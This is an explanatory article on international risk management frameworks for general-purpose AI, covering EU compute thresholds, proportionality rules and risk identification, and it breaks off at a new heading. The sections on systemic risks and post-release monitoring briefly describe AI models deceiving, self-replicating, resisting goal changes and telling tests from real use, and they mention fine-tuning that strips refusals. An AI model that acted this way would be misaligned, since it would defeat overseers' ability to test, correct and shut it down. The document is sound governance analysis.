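# Risk management frameworks for general-purpose AI in international governance

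## What a risk management framework is and who has issued one

A risk management framework is a written process for finding the risks in an activity, estimating their size, deciding which to accept, reducing the others, and making particular people responsible for the outcome. Banks, airlines and chemical plants have used such processes for decades. Since 2019, international bodies have asked organisations that develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) to adopt them too. From 2023 they shifted their attention to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms build into many products. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are the most familiar kind. Most general-purpose models are also generative, meaning they produce text, images, sound, video or code.

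Five texts contain most of what these bodies expect. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and published guidance on due diligence in 2026. The Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies issued the Hiroshima Code of Conduct in 2023, AI companies made the Seoul commitments in 2024, and the European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) in 2025. All five are voluntary for companies, although the EU Code is backed by a binding law.

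### Risk as probability and severity

Risk managers use the word "risk" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it can mean anything that might go wrong. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines it as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". The EU's AI Act has almost the same definition.

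Risk depends on both the probability and the severity of a harm. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a museum in one answer out of 50, and gives useful help to a poisoner in one answer out of 50 million. The first failure is a million times more likely, but almost nobody would call it the greater risk. The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them, so that a harm with probability *p* and severity *S* counts as *p* × *S*, and the total risk is the sum over all the harms listed. The definition of risk does not require multiplication, however, and many people would treat a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths very differently from one certain death, although the two products are equal. Developers also often lack good numbers for either quantity, in which case they may use a grid with labels such as "unlikely" and "severe".

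Frameworks differ in how they define risk and whose harm they count. The OECD notes in a glossary comparing the main texts that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the general risk standard ISO 31000 treat risk as having either good or bad outcomes. The OECD's own rules for business conduct focus on harm to people, society and the environment, including harm that a company is linked to through its business partners. A company that thinks of risk as harm to itself, such as lawsuits and lost customers, would identify different risks.

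### The four-part cycle

Bengio and colleagues sort risk management methods into four parts. A developer whose next model is very good at writing software might go through them as follows.

- **Identification** means finding, recognising and describing risks. Staff note that a model able to repair security flaws can also find them for an attacker.
- **Analysis and evaluation** means working out the level of each risk and comparing it with criteria for what is acceptable. Staff test how well the model breaks into practice systems, estimate the harm attackers could do with it, and hold the result against a limit that the company set beforehand.
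- **Mitigation** means choosing and applying measures that make the harm less likely or less severe. The company might filter requests, open the model only to customers it has vetted, or postpone the release.
- **Governance** ties this work to the way the organisation runs. It settles who may approve a release, who may stop one, who records incidents and how a worried employee can raise the alarm.

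The first three parts form a loop, with governance at the centre. A new filter changes the level of risk, so staff have to analyse the risk again, and a new group of customers may bring risks that nobody has described yet.

Most risk management standards have these components under other names. NIST calls identification "mapping", ISO 31000 calls it "scoping", and mitigation may be called "treatment" or "management". The word "evaluation" is especially confusing because it has two meanings. Risk evaluation means comparing a risk with the limit. A model evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do, and its results are one input to that comparison.

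The cycle describes current practice, and Bengio and colleagues do not recommend any policy based on it. They found limited evidence of how much these practices reduce real-world harm from AI, partly because there is so little incident reporting.

### Where general-purpose models strain the method

The cycle developed around products with a known use. The maker of an infusion pump knows that hospitals will use it to deliver drugs at a set rate. Its engineers can list the ways the pump could fail and test for each one, and hospitals receive the same device the engineers tested.

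Suppose a developer releases a language model. A software firm adjusts it to sound warmer and builds it into a health app, which a clinic offers to its patients. The patients ask about their medicines, and then about their debts and marriages. The developer could not have listed these uses in advance. It may not have known everything the model could do either, since some capabilities emerge unexpectedly in training and others appear only later, when a model gets more computing power for each answer or access to new tools. Control is also divided among the three organizations. The developer holds the training records, the software firm adjusted the model, and the clinic decided which patients would be offered the app.

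The adjustment in this example could realistically cause harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models retrained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice. The warmer models scored about as well as the others on standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have seen nothing wrong, and the software firm might have had no reason to look for a problem.

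In mature safety-critical industries, systems often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability. Computer scientists cannot yet give a comparable assurance that a general-purpose model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, so developers have to rely on weaker evidence when they set limits and judge whether a model is within them.

Some of the difficulty is international, which helps explain why bodies such as the G7 took up the subject. Of the notable models that developers released in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. Most governments therefore depend on the choices of foreign companies. A company that delays a release for more testing can also lose customers to a less careful rival, at home or abroad. Common expectations could ease both problems, but countries would give up some freedom to experiment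 with their own rules, and negotiations among governments with different priorities are slow.

### Providers, deployers and the value chain

Because so many firms share control, the instruments define their roles. A *provider* is the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. A *deployer* is the organisation that puts an AI system to use. In the health example, the developer is the provider of the model and the clinic is a deployer. The software firm, which comes between them, turned the model into a *system*, a model combined with the other components, such as a chat window, that make it usable.

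The *value chain* is all the organisations between the raw inputs of an AI system and the people it affects. It includes chip makers, cloud companies, investors and the firms that label training data, as well as providers and deployers. The OECD notes that some companies that develop AI systems also design and manufacture hardware or gather their own data, so one company may have duties at several points in the chain.

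In EU law, a *systemic risk* is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues use the same phrase for risks that arise when AI changes how people and institutions behave, such as disruption of the labour market. "Framework" can mean an international text or a *company safety framework*, the document in which one developer explains how it will manage severe risks from its own models. The EU Code's name for that document is a Safety and Security Framework.

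### The instruments from 2019 to 2026

The OECD Council adopted the AI Principles, formally the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on 22 May 2019. They were the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from them the following month. The Council changed the definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, and revised the text more widely on 3 May 2024. The OECD (2024) gave the emergence of general-purpose and generative AI as a reason for the second revision, which expanded the passage on risk management and moved it under accountability. Organisations that play an active role in an AI system's life cycle should now apply "a systematic risk management approach to each phase" of that cycle, according to their role and their ability to act. The Principles have 47 adherents,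 including the EU. An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, but it is a political commitment, and the other members expect each adherent to do its best to follow it.

The G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit to promote global guardrails for advanced AI, according to the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). On 30 October 2023 they welcomed the guiding principles the process had produced, along with a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, the Hiroshima Code. The Code has 11 actions and builds on the OECD Principles. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) describes it as voluntary guidance that companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups can endorse. Each jurisdiction may implement the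 actions in its own way. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 urged the OECD to find a way to monitor who applied the Code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* dates the resulting questionnaire for public reporting to February 2025. The questionnaire has since reached version 2.0.

The Seoul commitments have a separate origin, in the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. At the second summit, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The UK government emphasised the companies' geographical spread, with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates alongside the large American developers. According to the text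 in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined that month, bringing the total to 20 (MLex, 2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, lists 12 companies that had published such a framework by December 2025, all of them signatories. The commitments are voluntary and set no penalty for signatories that do not publish one.

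The EU Code is included here because it is the most detailed of the five frameworks, though unlike the other four it is a regional instrument tied to binding law. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates its publication to 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must show it another way. The duties took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates the start of the Commission's enforcement powers to 2 August 2026.

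The Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Only the safety and security chapter deals with risk management, and it applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which joined the Seoul commitments, is not on the list.

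By this time, China had issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had published a guide to generative AI. The OECD observed that the surge in frameworks was complicating matters for companies because jurisdictions define risk management differently. It responded with the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which is meant partly as a guide to the other frameworks. Two OECD committees approved it on 26 January 2026, and Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* gives 19 February as the publication date. The guidance is for enterprises along the whole value chain, including investors and businesses that only use AI. It applies to AI an older six-step process from the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Like those guidelines, it is voluntary for companies, although governments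 have committed to promoting the process.

| Instrument | Issuer | Addressee | Legal status | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | OECD Council | Governments that adhere, and organisations active in the life of an AI system | Non-binding; political commitment by governments | National policies in line with the principles |
| Hiroshima Code (2023) | G7 | Organisations developing advanced AI systems | Voluntary | Public report through the OECD questionnaire (since 2025) |
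| Seoul commitments (2024) | UK and South Korean governments, with the signatory companies | The 20 companies that signed | Voluntary | Published company safety framework |
| EU Code (2025) | European Commission; independent experts drafted it | Providers of general-purpose models; for the safety and security chapter, only those with systemic risk | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with the binding AI Act | Safety and Security Framework, and a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards |
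| OECD due diligence guidance (2026) | OECD | Enterprises along the whole value chain | Voluntary for companies | The enterprise's own due diligence process |

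## Who is covered and how much is asked of them

The instruments define their scope in different ways. Coverage under the EU's rules depends on how much computation a developer used to train a model. The Hiroshima Code's definition is broad enough to cover almost any organisation working on advanced AI, while coverage under the OECD guidance depends on a company's place in the value chain. The Seoul commitments apply only to the companies that signed them. The same company can therefore have detailed duties under one text and none under another.

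### Training compute in the EU

A model's training compute is the total number of simple calculations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, used to train it. It grows with the size of the model and the amount of training data. Developers can estimate it in advance because they have to reserve the chips.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower of two thresholds at 10²³ operations of training compute. Above it, the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about this much to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on a large amount of data. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile, and a model that can only transcribe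 speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10²⁴ operations to train it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵ operations. It presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore carries systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training starts.

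Under the EU AI Act, providers of all general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation, unless the model carries systemic risk.

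The Act applies to companies outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may also apply to models that a company never releases to the public. The guidelines give the example of a model used only internally, but for work essential to a product or service the company provides to others.

### A worked estimate

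For a common type of language model, the Commission accepts this approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word. The 6 arises because each parameter is used in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the model.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the higher threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁵, so the Act presumes systemic risk.

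| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Position under EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | General-purpose |
| 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, just below the higher threshold |
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to carry systemic risk |

The 100-billion-parameter model is close to the threshold. The Commission allows an error of 30% either way, so the true figure could be between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and about 1.2 × 10²⁵. The provider must also count the computation used for later fine-tuning and for generating any training text that is not publicly accessible, including discarded text. If a model of the same size generated 10 trillion tokens of such text, at about two operations per parameter per token, that would add 2 × 10²⁴ operations and bring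 the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵.

The formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many recent models use only some of theirs. If the 200-billion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters per token, training would take roughly 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold.

A developer can also estimate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed they achieved. Ten thousand chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days at 40% of that speed.

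In practice, the Commission depends on what providers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil society groups, supported by researchers and members of the European Parliament. The signatories wrote that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

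### What compute misses

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. One weakness is distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Under the guidelines, the student's provider does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher. The 30-billion-parameter model in the table would still be at about a quarter of the threshold even if its teacher had taken 10²⁶ operations to train. The compute used to generate private training text with the teacher does count, so a provider that relies heavily on such text could still cross the threshold.

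Compute spent when people use a model does not count either, so two models with the same training compute may differ greatly in what they can do. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues address part of this problem in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety and security chapter of the EU Code. They expect signatories to consider the computing resources available when the model is in use, and suggest a change in those resources as one possible trigger for new tests. But this helps only with models already in the systemic-risk category.

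Training methods improve over time, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. The leading developers also use more compute, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations falls further behind the best. A fixed compute threshold can therefore miss dangerous models that were trained efficiently and include ordinary models that are not dangerous.

Some risks depend on how many people use a model. A slight bias in hiring advice matters more if thousands of employers rely on the same model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure this reach so that it can count in the AI Act's systemic-risk classification. It belongs to a series of external studies on the Act that the Commission's Joint Research Centre published.

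Changes by other companies are harder still to deal with. The Commission regards a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, it looks for a modification that used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 200-billion-parameter model, a third is 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes only 1.2 × 10²¹, or 5,000 times less, yet that much or less might be enough to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The original provider remains responsible for making its safeguards robust, and under the EU Code they should withstand fine-tuning attacks.

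### Designation, rebuttal and pressure to change the threshold

The Act lets the Commission correct the threshold's errors in both directions. It can designate a model below 10²⁵ floating-point operations as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many businesses and individuals use it. The Commission could therefore designate a distilled model, or one that becomes much more capable when it has more time to reason.

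Designation is slower than a threshold, however. Someone has to notice the model and gather evidence, and the extra duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. By then the model may have been on the market for months, and if the provider released the parameters for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

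A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model should not be in the category. It has to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones, using evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there was none. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

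In August 2025, MLex reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold for systemic-risk duties to ease the burden on their own companies, and that Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs who led drafting of the EU Code, was among the experts who supported a revision. The drafters had written the Code's safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended reviewing compute thresholds regularly.

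The Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on MLex's account of an internal note. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the 10²⁵ threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass it in the following months.

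Raising the threshold would remove some ordinary models from the category, but it would also make it easier for developers to stay below it through distillation and efficient training. The Commission would then have to rely more on designation, so giving the designation criteria low priority seems ill-suited to a higher threshold.

### Broad definitions and the value chain

The Hiroshima Code covers advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) and generative systems, but it sets no numerical threshold and does not define "advanced" technically. Developers therefore cannot avoid coverage by distilling a large model into a smaller one, and there is no number to revise as technology changes. But the definition works only because the Code is voluntary. If a binding law used the same definition, a regulator would have to show that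 the law applied to a company before fining it, and the company could reasonably object that it had no way of knowing whether it was covered.

The OECD guidance is broader still, because it applies also to companies that only use AI. A bank that buys a chatbot can do little about how a developer trained the model, but it can test the chatbot on its own customers' questions, set terms in its contract and stop using the product.

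The EU's approach, which uses a compute threshold, suits a short list of demanding duties for a few companies, such as having experts test whether a model could help someone build biological weapons. It would be unreasonable to expect such testing from a bank that runs a chatbot. But a compute threshold would not identify the bank, which may be the only party able to see that its chatbot is giving harmful advice to people in debt.

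### How the EU Code adjusts its demands

Proportionality means that effort and paperwork should match the size of the risk and the capacity of the organisation. The EU Code puts these two considerations in separate recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide how people interpret the rest.

Under recital (c), scrutiny, and especially the level of detail in documents and reports, should be proportionate to the systemic risk at each point in the model's life. Developers also do not need to repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. To account for differences in capacity, recital (h) provides for simpler ways to comply for small and medium-sized enterprises and for "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that category but are not yet large.

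Small firms get these concessions:

- They may put less detail in the Model Report, to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary.
- They may make one member of the supervisory board mainly responsible for overseeing systemic risk, where a larger company would use a committee or an independent body.
- The supervisory board may check the risk process itself from time to time, for instance by approving the company's review of its framework. A larger company is expected to have an internal audit function or something equivalent.
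- They may ask the AI Office for support or resources when they arrange outside evaluations or give outside evaluators access to their models.

None of these exempts a small firm from identifying risks, running rigorous tests, setting limits or applying safeguards. It still has to look for outside evaluators and, like a large company, report a death linked to its model within 10 days.

The label "small" can also be misleading. The EU's usual definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise requires fewer than 250 staff and either annual turnover or a balance sheet total within a set limit. A start-up with billions in investment and almost no revenue could meet this definition, provided no larger company controls it. It could also rent enough chips to train a very capable model.

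### Similarly safe or safer models

The Code's most detailed concession is in Appendix 2, which allows lighter treatment for a "similarly safe or safer model". It does so because another full round of outside scrutiny may reveal little if a new model is no more dangerous than one already judged acceptable.

The developer first chooses a safe reference model. This model must either have completed the Code's full risk process, with its risks found acceptable and a Model Report filed with the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must know enough about how the reference model works and behaves, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

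The developer then makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. The new model must meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to believe that it has increased.

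Suppose a company makes a smaller, cheaper version of a model that it assessed last year. The new version scores lower on every relevant cyberattack test and has the same filters, so the company can skip outside evaluation of that risk. The company still needs outside evaluation for harmful manipulation, because it has tuned the new version for long, friendly conversations, which give the model a new way to influence people.

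A model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk needs no independent external evaluation of that risk before release, and its developer does not have to give outside researchers free access to study the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also does not have to update the Model Report every six months. The Code also waives the public summary of the Model Report for similarly safe or safer models. The developer still has to justify to the AI Office its comparison with the reference model. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

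This is a sensible way to save effort, but models released before July 2025 can serve as references even though nobody assessed them under the Code. The only protection is the rule about reasonable grounds for concern, and a company that never looked hard for problems may have few such grounds. The concession is also easiest to use for developers with earlier models of their own, since a newcomer rarely knows enough about a competitor's closed model to use it as a reference.

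### The exemption from security measures

The Code by Samwald and colleagues exempts a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one other whose parameters anyone can download. The commitment is meant to prevent theft and unauthorised release, and a thief would gain little from stealing a model when a better one is freely available. A developer may also stop applying the security measures to a model once it has published that model's parameters.

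The exemption greatly reduces the burden on small developers, because the full measures include encrypted storage, background checks, physical access controls and regular penetration testing. It also covers more models whenever someone releases a stronger open model, even if that model is unsafe or has never been assessed. One careless release could therefore lower the security required for every weaker model.

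Another practical difficulty is that the Code compares the models' "capabilities" in general, without explaining how to treat a mixed result. For example, a model may be worse than the best open model at mathematics and conversation but better at designing toxins. A developer should probably not claim the exemption for such a model, given the Code's instruction to interpret every measure in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk.

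### Dealing first with the worst harms

The OECD guidance uses proportionality mainly to set the order of work. A company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe and most likely ones, then address the rest. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right.

Take a firm of 30 people that uses one AI tool to write advertisements and another to rank job applicants. The advertisements contain mistakes every week. The ranking tool may be rejecting disabled applicants, who will probably never find out why. The firm should examine the ranking tool first, even if customers complain only about the advertisements.

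Under this approach, a company's size may affect how it organises its work and how quickly it can finish, but does not remove its responsibility. A company can tell whether the guidance applies without calculating anything. However, because the company sets its own priorities, it may underestimate a harm that is expensive to fix. The EU Code leaves less room for this because it requires every signatory to examine four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

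### Should the size of the company matter?

A hypothetical company with 25 employees distils a language model that is unusually good at virology. Training took 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so the Act does not presume systemic risk, and the company can release the model without the extra duties unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk. Another hypothetical company, with 80,000 employees, uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that translates and summarises documents. This model is well behind the frontier, but the company must notify the Commission and carry out the full set of duties unless it persuades the Commission to grant an exception.

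People who want requirements to depend on company size can point out that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A risk report may take a small company as many weeks as a large one, but in the small company it could occupy half the safety staff, who would otherwise be testing the model. Small firms have struggled even with the voluntary Hiroshima questionnaire. Heavy requirements may also protect large companies from competition, a particular worry in Europe, where most of the leading models come from abroad. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act partly reflect this view. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes, lists simpler obligations for smaller organisations among the main changes.

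The opposing argument is that a company's number of employees has no bearing on how much harm its model can do, for example by helping an attacker. A small company may even need more outside scrutiny, since it has fewer specialists to notice a mistake and may need its next release to avoid running out of money. A general exemption for small companies would also encourage large ones to develop risky models through small partners.

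Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) suggest a way to reduce costs without considering size. Developers would run cheap tests on every model and reserve the more rigorous and expensive safety evaluations for models that exceed a set level of capability or are meant for high-risk uses. This would require rigorous evaluations for the virology model but not for the translation model.

The case for basing requirements only on risk is stronger for tests and safeguards, because a dangerous model is no safer to release when its developer is short of staff. Company size is a better reason to relax requirements for committees, audit departments and the length of reports. The EU Code's concessions mostly follow this division, except that it also allows a shorter Model Report, which the AI Office relies on to judge whether the tests were adequate. A small firm could reasonably omit much of the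 background on its organisation, but the AI Office needs the same account of a dangerous capability regardless of company size.

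## Identifying risks across the life of a model

A company cannot test for, limit or report a risk that it has not thought of, so risk management starts with identification. The EU Code has the most detailed procedure for this. Its Commitment 2 calls for each signatory to carry out a structured search for a model's systemic risks and to write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm.

Tern is a hypothetical language model. Its developer, a company of 400 people, is training it with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The company plans to sell Tern for programming, research and customer service.

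### From a long list to a short one

The company first lists the large-scale harms that Tern might cause. The Code names five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company must also draw on a varied set of examples, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, concentration of power and intimate images made without consent.

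When compiling the list, staff have to consider incidents and near misses involving similar models, along with any warnings from the AI Office and its panel of independent scientists. They also gather information that is not tied to one model, for example by searching incident databases or interviewing experts and members of the public. Because good data on some risks does not exist yet, the Code directs signatories to extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption.

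The company then studies the sources and nature of each candidate risk. A source may be a capability, such as planning over long periods, a propensity (tendency), such as misleading users, or an affordance (something the model's surroundings allow it to do), such as using a payment system.

Under the Code, a risk must have three characteristics to be systemic, all of them from the AI Act. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Other characteristics strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, for instance if the harm would happen quickly or be hard to reverse.

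Suppose the company is unsure about three candidates:

- Tern gives poorer answers in Maltese than in English.
- Banks that use Tern to interpret financial news could all sell the same shares at once.
- Lonely people could come to depend on Tern and withdraw from their friends.

The company could reasonably drop the Maltese answers, because weaker models have the same fault. The share sales probably qualify, since banks would give such work only to a very capable model and the losses would spread. Emotional dependence is harder to classify. People have grown attached to much simpler chatbots, so the risk may not be specific to advanced capabilities. But a more capable model may be more engaging, and Tern could have millions of users.

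The company makes these judgements itself, and another provider could honestly reach different ones. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the AI Act builds the uncertainty about systemic risk into the law, as a "flexible yet uncertain legal category", rather than resolving it. In cases of doubt, the Code tells signatories to interpret the criteria in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm.

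### Four risks that every provider must examine

The company has to add four risks to its list, whatever its own search has found. The Code defines them as follows.

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** come from a model that enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials. This includes making the weapons much easier for a beginner to obtain, or much more destructive.
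- **Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals.
- **Cyber offence** means enabling sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by automating the search for security flaws and the writing of code that exploits them.
- **Harmful manipulation** means enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The Code pays particular attention to long conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

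*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes these four risks as a mandatory floor. Tern's developer must examine the risk from biological weapons even if it thinks of Tern as a programming tool, though it may conclude after testing that the risk is low. The floor is useful because companies have a commercial reason to keep their lists of risks short. But it may also encourage them to put nearly all their effort into these four risks, for which tests already exist, and to treat the search for other risks as a formality.

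### Writing scenarios

The company now needs scenarios for each risk. Under the Code, it can choose their number and level of detail, as long as both are appropriate.

The risk description "Tern could help hackers" is too vague to test. A more useful scenario might describe five criminals with ordinary programming skills who use Tern to find a flaw in scheduling software, write a program that locks hospital files, and attack 200 hospitals in a week. Staff can then test whether Tern finds flaws in unfamiliar software, whether the attack code it writes works, and how much help it needs to repeat an attack.

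The choice of scenario also affects how hard the testers try. The Code requires them to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who misuse it in the scenario. If the company imagines only amateurs, it can meet this standard with weaker tests and may underestimate what a professional gang could do with Tern.

### From training to the yearly review

The Code spreads this work over the whole life of the model. Tern's first 21 months might look like this:

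| Month | Event | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| January | Training starts, and the company notifies the Commission | Confirms its framework within four weeks, including the trigger points for light tests |
| April | Training passes 2 × 10²⁵ operations, one of the trigger points | Runs automated tests, finds a jump in cyberattack scores and starts thorough cyber tests early |
| July and August | Training ends | Carries out a full assessment |
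| September | Release | Starts monitoring |
| December | Tern is ready to browse the web and make payments | Completes a new full assessment before customers get these tools |
| June | Six months have passed since the last update of the Model Report | Updates it again, unless Tern has not changed or a more capable model is less than a month away |
| September | A year has passed since release | Reviews the framework |

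The tests during training are meant to give an early warning. They can be quick and automated, and they do not have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. The company chooses the trigger points for these tests and justifies them in its framework. It might base them on time, training compute, a stage of development, the number of people with access, or new tools.

A full assessment takes the model through the whole risk management cycle, and the company repeats the cycle until it finds the risks acceptable. The new tools require another full assessment even though Tern's parameters have not changed. Tern could already write a fraudulent email for a criminal, and with the tools it could also register a fake website and move the victim's money. More training, or more computing power for each answer, can have a similar effect. The company may also have to reopen the assessment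 if customers start using Tern in a very different way, if a similar model causes a serious incident or nearly does, or if better test methods cast doubt on the earlier results. The company must complete the new assessment before it makes a deliberate change. When an outside development prompts the reassessment, the company only has to update its report within "a reasonable amount of time", a loose deadline for a model already in use.

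The yearly review covers the company's process as well as Tern. Staff check whether the framework suits the company's current models and those it expects over the next 12 months. They also record every time the company failed to follow the framework, and why. A serious incident or a major change in how the company develops models can bring the review forward.

### Monitoring after release

Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Observing a model in use can reveal some of what the tests missed.

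The Code gives 11 examples of monitoring methods that signatories must take into account. They include anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, searches of public forums and known malware, and analysis of usage records that protects privacy. If the company offers its own products based on Tern, it must monitor the model in those products too. It has less information when other firms run the model. If it published Tern's parameters, it could not see what people did with the model on their own computers and would depend on reports and outside research.

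The company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of Tern and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need the second version because safeguards can hide a capability that an attacker may later uncover. The company must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

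Providers and regulators are still working out how to use this information. At a meeting of the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how data on real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

### Starting from people's rights

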